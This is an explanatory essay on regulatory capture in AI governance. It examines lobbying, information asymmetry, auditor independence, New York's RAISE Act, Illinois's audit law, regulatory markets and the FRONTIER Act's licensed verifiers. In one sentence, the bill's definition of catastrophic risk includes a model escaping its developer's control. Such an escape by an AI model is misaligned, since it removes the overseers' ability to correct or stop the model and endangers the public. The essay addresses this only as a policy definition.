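# Regulatory Capture and Third-Party Auditors in AI Governance

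## Regulators, developers and third-party auditors

Regulatory capture is a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from the regulated industry's influence on policymakers. The idea comes from the study of older industries. In AI governance, people apply it to the government bodies that oversee, or may soon oversee, the companies that train AI models (developers), especially those that train the most capable models (frontier developers). These companies could gain or lose a great deal of money depending on how strict the rules are. They also hold most of the information officials would need to write good rules, and they keep much of it secret.

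A popular remedy for capture is a third-party auditor, a person or body other than the developer or the regulator that examines the developer and reports what it finds. Outside inspectors have long checked company accounts and food supply chains. There is dispute over whether such an auditor would make capture less likely or would only give the industry one more body to capture.

### Regulatory capture

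The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in 1971. He argued that established companies welcome strict regulation, such as a licensing requirement, because it keeps new competitors out. Later scholars widened the idea to include the opposite case, in which an industry gets rules that are too weak, or no rules at all. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on this later work and counts a policy outcome as capture only if it goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. This definition excludes bad policies that officials arrived at on their own, as well as rules that companies lobbied for but that benefit the public.

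Whether a company's participation in rulemaking amounts to regulatory capture depends on the policy that results. Companies comment on draft rules, testify, and send engineers to explain how a system works. Wei and colleagues regard some of this as inevitable and even desirable, since regulators need the technical knowledge, in AI more than in most fields.

Capture is hard to diagnose because people disagree about what the public interest in AI is. In 17 interviews conducted by Wei and colleagues, policy experts named 14 different goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. Someone who puts innovation first and someone who puts safety first can disagree about whether the same lenient rule reflects industry capture. Companies also accuse each other and regulators of capture when it suits them, so an accusation is weak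 evidence that capture has occurred.

### Information asymmetry and trade secrets

A company can steer an agency without bribing or threatening anybody. Suppose an agency must decide whether a new chatbot is safe enough to sell, but can't run its own tests. It asks the developer for test results. The developer ran fifty tests, the chatbot did badly on five, and the developer sends the other forty-five. The results it sends are accurate, and the officials, who are honest, read all of them and approve the product. A year later, the officials have to write a rule about which tests every developer must run, and only the developer's employees know enough to propose a list.

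Economists call it information asymmetry when a regulated company knows facts that its overseer needs but lacks. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has struggled to assess medical devices that use AI and has largely deferred to the manufacturers' own benchmarks, which rest on limited data about past cases. Information asymmetry also exists within companies. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) observes that the staff who carry out a developer's safety measures know things about those measures that senior managers and the board of directors do not.

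Trade secret law protects much of this undisclosed information. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Protection lasts as long as the information stays secret, whereas a patent gives the inventor a monopoly on an invention for a fixed number of years in exchange for publishing it.

Much of what an overseer would want to know about an AI model can fit that description, including the training data, the training methods (including engineers' unwritten know-how), and the weights. The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who copies them has in effect copied the model.

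Developers often publish summaries of their own test results, but Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that these rarely give the precise test conditions, or enough detail to tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. A developer can also use a model internally without selling it. If it keeps its most dangerous systems for itself, testing its public products will not reveal them.

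Developers withhold some information for safety, such as how exactly a model might help someone make a biological weapon. They may also withhold information to protect trade secrets or, less creditably, to limit the risk they face from their own practices. *AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) lists both of these motives for keeping AI systems opaque, along with competitive advantage. An outsider has trouble telling which motive applies without seeing the information.

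### The regulator, the intermediary and the target

The textbook picture of regulation has two parties, a regulator that makes rules and a target that has to follow them. Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal (2017), in *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries*, proposed adding a third, the intermediary. With the initials R, I and T, the picture changes from

R → T

to

R → I → T.

An intermediary in their sense is anyone who works with a regulator, directly or indirectly, to change how the target behaves. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) gives examples as varied as companies that sell audits and certificates, charities that set fair-trade standards, and independent national bodies that monitor human rights. Regulators turn to intermediaries for something they are short of, usually expertise or staff. An intermediary can also report how well a rule works in practice, so that the regulator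 can revise it. A third-party auditor of AI developers fits the model well.

Intermediaries have goals of their own, so Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal treat the choice of intermediary as an important question in itself in their follow-up essay, *Enriching the RIT framework*. Adding a third party also creates new places where capture can occur. According to *Private regulatory capture via harmonization* (2019), researchers who use the model have studied targets that capture intermediaries and intermediaries that capture regulators. Auditor capture occurs when the intermediary is an auditor and the target captures it, so that the auditor serves the company it examines instead of the people who rely on its report.

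The arrows in the model all point towards the target, and most proposals for AI auditing follow the same pattern, with the auditor examining the developer and reporting to the regulator. But a third party can also examine the regulator and report to the public. Something close to this happened with face recognition. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, regularly tested commercial face-recognition software, but according to Raji and colleagues, it did not measure whether the software worked equally well for different groups of people before 2019. For years its tests missed that the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. It took an outside audit, the Gender Shades project of the Algorithmic Justice League, to draw attention to the problem.

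Gender Shades examined companies' products, but it also revealed a gap in the government's own testing. An auditor who needs a licence from the regulator may have good reason to play down the regulator's failings, even if they inspect developers very well.

### Internal, hired and uninvited auditors

An audit compares what an organisation or its product does with a standard. Farley and Lansang classify auditors by their relationship to the organisation.

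Internal auditors are employees of the company they examine. They can question the engineers directly and inspect the system without revealing company secrets to outsiders. Their work sometimes prevents harm, as in 2015, when an internal review at Amazon stopped the company from deploying a tool for screening job applicants that discriminated against women. But the company chooses the audit standard and decides whether to disclose the result. Its lawyers may even prefer that no one investigate, because a company that knows about a problem is easier to sue.

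Hired auditors are outsiders working under contract, with more access than a stranger and more independence than an employee. The contract is their weak point, because an auditor who wants to be rehired has a motive to find few problems. Many companies avoid even this much scrutiny. Cathy O'Neil, who founded the algorithm-auditing firm ORCAA, has said that she most often loses jobs because the prospective client's lawyers fear an audit will find a problem the company cannot fix and take away its "plausible deniability".

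Uninvited auditors, mostly academics and journalists, are the most independent auditors but have the least access. They can study a system's outputs, but they have to guess at the data and algorithm behind them, and the company can shut them out. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying how its advertising system might amplify political misinformation. Facebook said they had broken its terms of service by collecting data automatically.

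Writers define "third-party auditor" differently. Farley and Lansang reserve the term for uninvited auditors and call hired ones "external". Raji and colleagues describe an older convention in which a company's check on itself is a first-party audit, a check by a customer or another contractual partner is a second-party audit, and only an independent body, which may be a government agency, performs a third-party audit. Most writers on frontier AI follow the broad definition, which counts both hired and uninvited auditors as third parties, so a reader can infer very little from the term alone about how independent an auditor is or how much it saw.

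Outside assessors of frontier models often have to trade independence for access. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments today rely on public information and products that anyone can use. When a developer grants more access, it usually does so under a private contract, and it can influence the timing and scope of the work and whether the findings are published.

### Compliance audits and adequacy assessments

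Auditors also differ in what they assess. Most frontier developers have a safety framework, a document describing how the developer will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of twelve companies that had published one by May 2025. A compliance audit checks whether a developer follows the law or its own framework. An adequacy assessment judges whether the framework and the measures taken under it are good enough to keep the risk acceptable.

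A developer's framework might promise to test every new model, before release, for its ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon. The compliance auditor checks, mostly through records and interviews, whether the developer ran the test on time and acted on the score as promised. A developer can pass this audit even if no model ever fails the test. The adequacy assessor examines whether the test would catch a dangerous model and whether the promised response would then be enough.

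Josephine Schwab bases her criticism of New York's AI safety law on this difference. In *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* (2026), she argues that punishing developers only for breaking their own frameworks rewards the developer that promises least. She compares compliance-only auditing to a detective checking only that a suspect's alibi is consistent.

This seems right, but compliance audits still have some value. Homewood and colleagues note from research in other fields that people work more carefully when they expect an audit. Employees also sometimes tell an outside reviewer about lapses they never reported to their managers. More ambitious audits are difficult because, as Schwab concedes, there is no accepted standard for adequacy. Even compliance can be hard to check when the promise is only to keep risk "low". According to the *International AI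 Safety Report 2026*, safety frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk, unlike risk rules in aviation or nuclear power.

### From proposal to law, 2020–2026

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., April 2020), an early and influential proposal, set out ways for developers to support their safety claims with evidence. The report grew out of a workshop held a year earlier, and its several dozen authors included academics and staff of OpenAI and Google. They accepted that developers had good reasons to protect commercial secrets, but saw that those reasons could become an excuse for avoiding scrutiny. They proposed giving third-party auditors privileged and secure access to the private information so that the auditors could check whether developers' claims were accurate.

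The paper did not settle on who should do the auditing. The auditor might be an independent body with government backing and the power to impose penalties, or a private expert organisation. Government agencies might do the whole job among themselves, or a company might audit itself and publish part of the results. The paper acknowledged that nobody had yet established techniques for auditing AI systems, and it left open who would pay. It recommended that a task force study how to conduct and fund such audits. It stated firmly that private auditing should complement government regulation and not replace it.

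Policy lagged behind for some years, and in 2022 Raji and colleagues complained that lawmakers' proposals still focused on companies auditing themselves. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that called for, among other things, guidance on auditing AI capabilities, but the Trump administration rescinded it in January 2025. Voluntary efforts went a little further. By May 2025 two developers, Anthropic and G42, had committed to commissioning outside reviews of whether they followed their safety frameworks.

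In January 2026 Miles Brundage, lead author of the 2020 report and by then at the auditing institute AVERI, published *Frontier AI Auditing* with a largely new group of co-authors. The paper developed the task-force idea into a detailed design with several levels of assurance, the top two of which the group described as not yet feasible. A month later the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that outside checks on developers' compliance with their frameworks remained limited, partly because no standardised external audits existed.

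Legislation followed within months. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act had already imposed transparency duties on large developers, but neither required audits. On July 6, 2026, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, the first state law to require frontier developers to hire an independent third party for an annual audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that this is a compliance audit, in which the auditor confirms that a company meets its own standards. More legislation may follow. In September, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) described a "growing chorus" of calls for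 independent assessment and surveyed further state and federal bills. The Illinois audit duties do not begin until January 1, 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), so no developer has yet had to undergo an audit under the Act.

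## How capture happens, and how much of it AI policy shows

### Rules that keep rivals out, and rules that never come

Stigler's theory depends on which companies can afford to comply with a rule. Suppose a licence to train large AI models costs $20 million a year in tests, paperwork and lawyers. An established company with $10 billion in sales can easily pay that, but a start-up with $30 million in sales can't pay it and stay in business. The licence leaves the established company with fewer competitors, so the company may well lobby for it.

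Later scholars extended the theory to weak and absent rules. They include the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who reviewed the field in 2006, and the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who has studied the drug industry's influence on the Food and Drug Administration. Wei and colleagues drew on the work of both. Industry influence can also add a convenient exemption to a rule or leave a good rule unenforced. One interviewee gave the example of Facebook, which let advertisers target housing ads by race for years while the responsible officials failed to understand what was happening. This counts as capture only if the company's influence kept the officials ignorant.

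Most commentators on AI still mean Stigler's version when they say "regulatory capture", and some use it to argue for less regulation. Most of the policy experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared weak rules or none, and only three talked about companies using regulation against competitors. One of those three thought AI companies weren't yet selling enough to bother. That argument was stronger in early 2024 than it is now. Another thought the tactic was pointless because billion-dollar training runs already keep rivals out.

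### The channels of influence

Lobbying is the easiest channel to see. Industry organisations hired 85 percent of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023, according to a count that Wei and colleagues cite. That year, 77 percent of the registered meetings that senior members of the European Commission held on AI were with AI companies and their associations. Trade associations give companies' lobbying more weight, because officials tend to treat an association's position as the whole industry's consensus, even when a few large members decided it. Wei and colleagues also note that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive when they speak to officials in private.

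Another channel is the revolving door, the movement of people between government and industry. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs known as a critic of the technology industry, co-founded the AI developer Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from some requirements. The revolving door can also affect officials who never leave government, since anyone who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Companies also help pay for technical staff inside government. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that offices with more technical expertise were less likely to propose the most extreme forms of regulation, which might reflect either capture or competence.

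Companies can also control what officials know. OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, when other developers still usually released such details. Interviewees more often talked about agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider. A company might warn that any regulation will let China win, or steer a meeting into technical detail, where it knows more than anyone else present.

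A developer can also offer its own practice as the model for a law. Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. One interviewee thought that announcements like this were in effect setting the agenda for regulation. Three years later, the Illinois law required auditors to check developers against frameworks the developers write themselves. Wei and colleagues point out that self-regulation is often beneficial, and a working voluntary practice is a sensible place for a legislator to start. The danger is that nobody then asks what the framework would contain if someone else had written it.

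Companies can influence officials through shared culture, without secrecy or payment. Officials come to share the industry's sense of who counts as an expert. Executives who oppose regulation like to describe outside critics as out of date and "the builders" as the only people who understand the technology. Some politicians enjoy being close to a famous chief executive. But none of the interviewees thought that officials had come to identify with the AI industry the way the legal scholar James Kwak says financial regulators identified with the banks.

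Companies can also influence officials through people the officials trust. Academics often depend on companies for money and computing power, and a company can fund and promote researchers who already agree with it without having to change anyone's mind. Universities sometimes join campaigns too, which makes the campaigns look less like lobbying. Field (2025), in *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, reported that a group of technology companies and academic institutions had spent roughly $17,000 to $25,000 on advertisements against New York's RAISE Act, and that the advertisements may have reached more than two million people.

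In the media, the imbalance shows in whom reporters quote. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of the *New York Times*'s AI coverage in which 67 percent of quotations came from technology companies and 6 percent from civil society groups. However, two experts in the interview study said that some outlets were strongly hostile to the industry.

Private regulators, such as standards bodies and auditors, are open to most of the same pressures as governments. Large companies can afford to send staff to every standards meeting, and one interviewee suspected some of them of deliberately slowing the work. Another interviewee said that AI auditors attend and speak at the same events as the companies they may have to judge. This is weak evidence of auditor capture, but in early 2024 there were few AI auditors to observe.

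### How common capture is

Wei and colleagues showed their interviewees a table of mechanisms and asked which mattered most in AI policy at the time.

| Mechanism | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence through academics | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| Social and technical status | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |
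| Donations and gifts | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 |
| Flooding officials with information | 1 |

These counts record the opinions of interviewees, who came mostly from think tanks, advocacy groups and universities, plus one current and one former congressional staffer. The researchers chose them for their expertise and availability, and did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The fifteen mentions of agenda-setting show that people who follow AI policy closely are worried about it, but not that it changed a policy.

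Most of the same people did not believe that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured, although many were uneasy about how much influence the industry had. There was little policy to capture in early 2024, when neither the United States, the United Kingdom nor the European Union was enforcing any regulation of general-purpose AI. But under the broad definition, a lack of rules can itself be a result of capture, so their answer is still somewhat informative.

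Birhane and colleagues are far more alarmed and want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. They listed 27 mechanisms, ranging from lobbying and bribery to "playing victim". Two team members read each of 100 news articles and marked the mechanisms they found. The final count was 249 instances, and only 11 articles contained none.

The number depends heavily on which articles the team read. It drew 25 at random from a pool of articles that its own experts had deliberately collected on regulation and the capture of public debate. The other 75 were Reuters reports published around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The team filtered 24,629 search results by source, title words and relevance to AI regulation, then sampled from what remained. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the hand-collected articles and 3 percent of the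 Reuters ones. Even the Reuters articles can't show how often officials make decisions free of such pressure, because uneventful decisions rarely make the news.

The labels were also hard to apply. Before discussing their choices, the two readers had marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 of the 100 articles and had no mechanism in common in 35. They then discussed each disagreement until they reached a consensus. In one case, a reader had marked a partnership between Mistral and the German defence company Helsing as economic coercion of a government. The team dropped the label after deciding that only explicit threats should count. This method is reasonable, but another team could have reached a rather different total.

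A more basic problem is that Birhane and colleagues count a tactic whether or not any policy changed, so an instance need not be capture as Wei and colleagues define it. Apart from attempts to shape public debate, the largest group in their data is companies breaking or stretching existing laws on matters such as privacy and copyright. That may be serious misconduct, but breaking a rule doesn't amount to capturing whoever made it. The team acknowledges that the study measures neither the extent of capture nor its causes, so its 249 labels on news articles can't establish that there is an emergency, though there may be one.

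The study is more useful for the specific cases it collects. It found ten high-profile instances of the revolving door, six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of the ten, the official still held a stake in a company while in office. An investigator could look into what the official decided in each case.

When a US federal agency considers a rule, it usually publishes a notice and invites public comments. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has argued that companies can capture this process by submitting more technical material than anyone else can match. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal notices about AI, using language models to identify the sources each comment cited.

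They found little sign of it. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual companies did, perhaps because companies leave the legal argument to the associations that represent them. All types of organisation commonly cited their own work, but 38 organisations accounted for more than half of these self-citations, and they included universities and civil society groups as well as companies.

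This is mildly reassuring about public comments but is little evidence about information asymmetry. The industry's advantage lies mostly in unpublished facts, such as test results that exist only on a company's servers, and a commenter has no source to cite for those. A company that can get a private meeting also has less need to write a well-sourced comment. Tran and colleagues could not measure the comments' effect, partly because many of the notices never led to a regulation. They cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, which found that about two-thirds of the times an agency cited a comment, it made no change to the binding text.

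### New York's lost audit

The three studies are good evidence that companies try to influence AI policy in many ways, but they don't reliably measure how often the companies succeed. Judging success requires following a particular rule from draft to law. New York's RAISE Act is a good candidate because several versions of its text are public.

Alex Bores, the state legislator who co-wrote the bill, described its early history in an interview for Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill* (2025). He sent a first draft to all the major developers in August 2024 and received their proposed edits. He collected further edits on a second draft in December, and again after publishing the bill in March 2025. The legislature amended it in May and June.

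The March version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, show the auditor unredacted material and publish a redacted report. The audit would have covered compliance with the whole section of the law that required appropriate safeguards against unreasonable risk and banned the release of any model that would create such a risk. An auditor could hardly have checked this without judging whether the safeguards were good enough, so the compliance audit would have involved a good deal of adequacy assessment.

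The bill texts show that the New York legislature dropped the audit requirement before passing the bill. The State Senate's first amended text included the requirement, but the text that both chambers passed in June did not. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights instead writes that New York "initially passed" an audit requirement and that negotiations under heavy industry influence then removed it. The governor's negotiations, which attracted most of the publicity, came months after the bill passed.

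Industry influence is a plausible explanation for the clause's deletion, but the available evidence doesn't prove it. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) reports concerns about the clause's cost and effectiveness for developers. In the same week, an expert working group in California published a final report recommending third-party audits, so there was also respectable independent advice in favor of them. Bores has described several rounds of company edits, but in the interview he didn't say whether any company had asked for this deletion.

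The pressure on Governor Kathy Hochul is better documented. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) reported that trade groups including NetChoice turned to her after lobbying the legislature without success. Tech:NYC, an industry association, wanted the law to look more like California's. The American Prospect reported that Tech:NYC and Ron Conway, a venture capitalist who opposed the bill, had each recently held fundraisers for her. Meanwhile, a super PAC, a campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited sums, was running advertisements against Bores, a candidate for Congress. Its funders included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

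In December Hochul proposed replacing the bill with a nearly word-for-word copy of California's law. In the compromise that followed, legislators won a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and a new state office to oversee AI, but they lost the ban on releasing unsafe models (City & State, *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins*, 2025). The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the result as a positive step, while the bill's Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, called it the strongest law in the country. Both could be right, because California had the only similar state law.

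This looks more like capture than anything in the interviews or the news articles, because the industry asked for a specific change and then largely got it. But Carpenter has warned that a rule matching a group's wishes does not prove capture. A governor might want to spare companies two different sets of rules even if no donor asked. Money also came from the other side. Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* (SB 53 is the California law) reported that Bores had held a fundraiser that raised $250,000 for Hochul. Her office said that donations had no impact on government decisions. Anyone who thinks the original bill was too strict will also deny that the public lost anything.

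### Why would a company support an audit?

Two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, endorsed an Illinois bill requiring audits. NetChoice and two other technology groups opposed it, arguing that there were not yet any certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. In September 2026, OpenAI also backed the audit requirement in the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

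Stigler's theory could explain this. Both companies already have safety frameworks and people to carry them out, so an audit would cost them less than it would cost a rival starting from nothing. The former congressional staffer in the interview study similarly said that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors have to bear the same expense. But the Illinois audit applies only to the leading developers, so any competitive advantage would have to be over other large companies, not small start-ups.

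The broader theory suggests a different motive, which is that the companies supported a weak audit to avoid a strong one. A company that promises little is unlikely to fail a compliance audit, and can point to its clean report whenever someone proposes a stricter law.

Or they may have thought the law was a good idea, for reasons that would not make it a case of capture. A developer that takes expensive precautions has an interest in proving that it does to customers and governments, who otherwise have to take its word for it. Some staff may want the industry to be safer, and one interviewed expert believed that some companies sincerely put public safety first.

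A theory that counts both opposition to audits in New York and support for them in Illinois as signs of capture can't be proved wrong, which is a good reason to distrust it. An endorsement is weak evidence for or against capture. OpenAI's record is hard to interpret because the company backs audits in Illinois and Washington, while its president helps fund a group that attacked the person who wrote New York's bill. The company and its president may disagree, or both may object to some laws but not others.

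Better evidence would start with the edits the companies proposed in private. If OpenAI or Anthropic asked Illinois for a tougher audit than it got, it would be hard to keep suspecting that they wanted a weak one. That suspicion would grow if either company endorsed the bill only after legislators had removed a stronger provision. Figures on what the audit costs each developer would help test Stigler's version of capture.

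The next round of bills could reveal more about why companies support audits, provided that the bills set stricter requirements. A proposed amendment to New York's RAISE Act, part of which is on Smith Moses's website, would require yearly third-party verification. But it would again measure developers only against their own frameworks, so a company could support it for any of the reasons above. A bill that required the auditor to judge whether the framework was good enough would be a harder test of companies' support.

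The public will benefit if the Illinois audits uncover real lapses and developers fix them, even if the companies backed the law for selfish reasons. But the case for capture will be much stronger if every developer passes every year while serious incidents continue.

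## The case for licensed private verifiers

The Illinois audit lets each developer set its own safety standards, and an auditor then checks whether the developer followed them. Supporters of licensed private verifiers want the government to set the required level of safety and private specialists to check whether developers meet it. Unlike a private company, an elected government has the authority to decide how much risk the public should bear, but it struggles to hire people who can measure that risk, whereas specialist companies can hire them.

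### Regulatory markets

The best-known version of this idea comes from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who first proposed it in December 2019 and developed it further in *Regulatory Markets*. Under their proposal, the government would set an outcome and license private regulators that can show they know how to achieve it. Companies would have to buy services from a licensed regulator, and the regulators would compete for their business.

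The outcome a government requires can be a number, such as how many fraudulent transactions a bank's systems approve, or a principle, such as a reasonably low accident rate for self-driving cars. Suppose a government decides that banks may approve at most one fraudulent payment in 100,000. A company that wants a licence to verify banks must show that its methods keep them within that limit. It might write rules and send inspectors, as an agency would, or build software that samples a bank's transactions automatically. If a rival builds software that catches more fraud for less money, the banks have a reason to switch. Officials have to check the fraud figures, but they don't have to understand the software.

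Hadfield and Clark want a market of private regulators mainly because they think AI oversight needs tools that largely don't exist yet, and they doubt that the public sector will build them. They also expect these regulators to work worldwide, licensed by each country, even while governments disagree about what to require.

Some supporters of licensed private verifiers are otherwise wary of regulation. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had long wanted to leave AI regulation to the industry, but in 2024 he called for a market of AI testing companies. The policy writer Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Private bodies working under government authority would certify developers that opted in, and those developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their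 models.

Fathom, a nonprofit, campaigns for independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or approves to assess AI developers. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that AI changes too fast for fixed rules, and that competing verifiers can keep up if they have to answer for real-world outcomes.

Clark's company would be a customer in such a market, and a developer might like the idea simply because it could replace a private verifier but not a government inspector. The argument is serious, but that possible motive is a reason to examine it closely.

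### The technical and democratic deficits

Hadfield and Clark think current AI regulation has two faults. One, which they call the technical deficit, is that the rules don't specify in any detail what developers' systems must do. Under Canada's toy regulations, by contrast, a soft toy fails if its fabric, held at 45 degrees, catches fire within one second of touching a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. Nobody has written anything comparable for AI. A law can require a hiring system to be fair, but statisticians have several measures of fairness, and no system can satisfy all of them at once. The EU's AI Act requires companies to identify and reduce their risks but doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable or how to measure it.

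Hadfield and Clark argue that governments are wrong to hope that standards organisations will fill this gap, as they have in other industries. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has published a standard for managing AI systems. A company following it adopts a policy on responsible AI, chooses objectives such as fairness and documents its progress towards them, but still decides what fairness means and how much of it is enough. A compliance audit against a developer's own safety framework has the same weakness.

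Even if the standards bodies supplied the missing numbers, they would be making political decisions without authority from voters, a problem called the democratic deficit. Most of the experts on ISO's technical committees work for the companies that will adopt the standards, and the public has to pay to read the result. Hadfield and Clark spent about $2,500 on fourteen AI standards. Few people objected when engineers agreed on screw threads, or when the Franklin Institute, a private body, wrote safety standards for steam boilers in 1836, because everyone wanted to prevent riverboat explosions. But people disagree about how much risk to accept in return for the benefits of AI. Hadfield and Clark think more open committees would not solve this, because private bodies would still be making the choice.

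In a regulatory market, elected governments choose the outcome and competing companies work out how to reach it. The proposal is more convincing about what is wrong with existing regulation than about how to fix it, at least for frontier AI. The division of labour works only if officials can state the outcome without much technical knowledge and then see whether it happened. Bank fraud meets that condition, since frauds are common and the victims complain. Catastrophes are rare, so a verifier with unsafe clients may have the same record for years as one with safe clients. The government could choose a substitute target, such as how often testers can get instructions for a weapon out of a model, but choosing a good one takes the expertise that the government lacks. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets won't work in all circumstances.

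### The FRONTIER Act

In Congress, the FRONTIER Act applies the idea to the largest AI companies. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists two more sponsors from each party. The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets out duties that grow with the developer's size.

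| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a compliance auditor every year |
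| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Retain a licensed IVO to assess whether its safety measures are adequate |

Larger developers have all the duties of smaller ones, so a very large developer would need both a compliance auditor and an IVO.

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the bill the strongest proposal Congress has produced on frontier AI, but he sees gaps in these thresholds. A developer counts as very large only if it passes both the revenue test and the spending test, so a company with no sales could spend well over $10 billion on research without having to hire an IVO. Because its revenue would be below $50 million, it would also escape the compliance audit. Another gap is that officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If a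 developer learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models could fall outside the law.

The compliance auditor must be competent but does not need a federal licence. It reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its own framework, describes any important departures from it, and assesses the company's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The developer pays for the audit, but payment can't depend on the result. This is close to the Illinois audit, but improves on it by having a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, write minimum requirements for safety frameworks. A developer could then no longer pass by promising almost nothing.

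The IVO has the harder job of judging whether the developer's framework, management and safety measures achieve what the bill calls "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model has to do so in one of a few ways, such as helping to make a weapon or escaping its developer's control. Precautions are acceptable if they ensure that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

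This definition hands much of the political choice back to private companies. A model might be expected to save 10,000 lives by speeding up medical research, but have a one-in-1,000 chance of helping somebody start a pandemic that kills five million people. The expected number of deaths is 5,000, fewer than the number of lives saved. Many voters would still refuse the gamble, and they might ask who produced the 10,000 estimate. Under the bill, an IVO could make this decision using its client's forecast of the benefits.

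The Under Secretary could narrow the IVO's discretion. The bill requires regulations that set minimum requirements for assessments, and nobody can get an IVO licence until the Under Secretary has found every part of their plan adequate. An official who used these powers fully would be setting the outcome, as Hadfield and Clark intended, but one who approved every plan would recreate the democratic deficit, so it matters who holds the job. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that in the July bill the Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary, whereas the president appoints and the Senate confirms all the department's other under secretaries.

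The starting date also gives the Under Secretary a lot of power. Very large developers would have to hire an IVO within a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with room for a client. This addresses the complaint that the law would force companies to hire auditors who do not exist. But if the Under Secretary never licensed anyone, whether out of caution or because the industry preferred it, the duty would never begin.

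### From the IVO's report to an emergency order

The IVO decides how often to report, but it must do so at least once every six months. Each report starts a short timetable.

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| Day 0 | The IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time |
| Day 14 | The developer tells the IVO in writing how it will carry out the recommended corrections |
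| 7 days after that reply | The IVO gives the developer a signed opinion on whether those steps are enough |
| Day 30 | The developer sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes the IVO's opinion, and publishes the report with redactions |

Delivering the IVO's report to the developer and officials at the same time is a simple and useful protection against auditor capture. A developer that saw the finished report first could press for milder wording before any official knew what the original contained. The developer can still argue with the IVO during the assessment, when the IVO's staff are in its offices and talking to its engineers.

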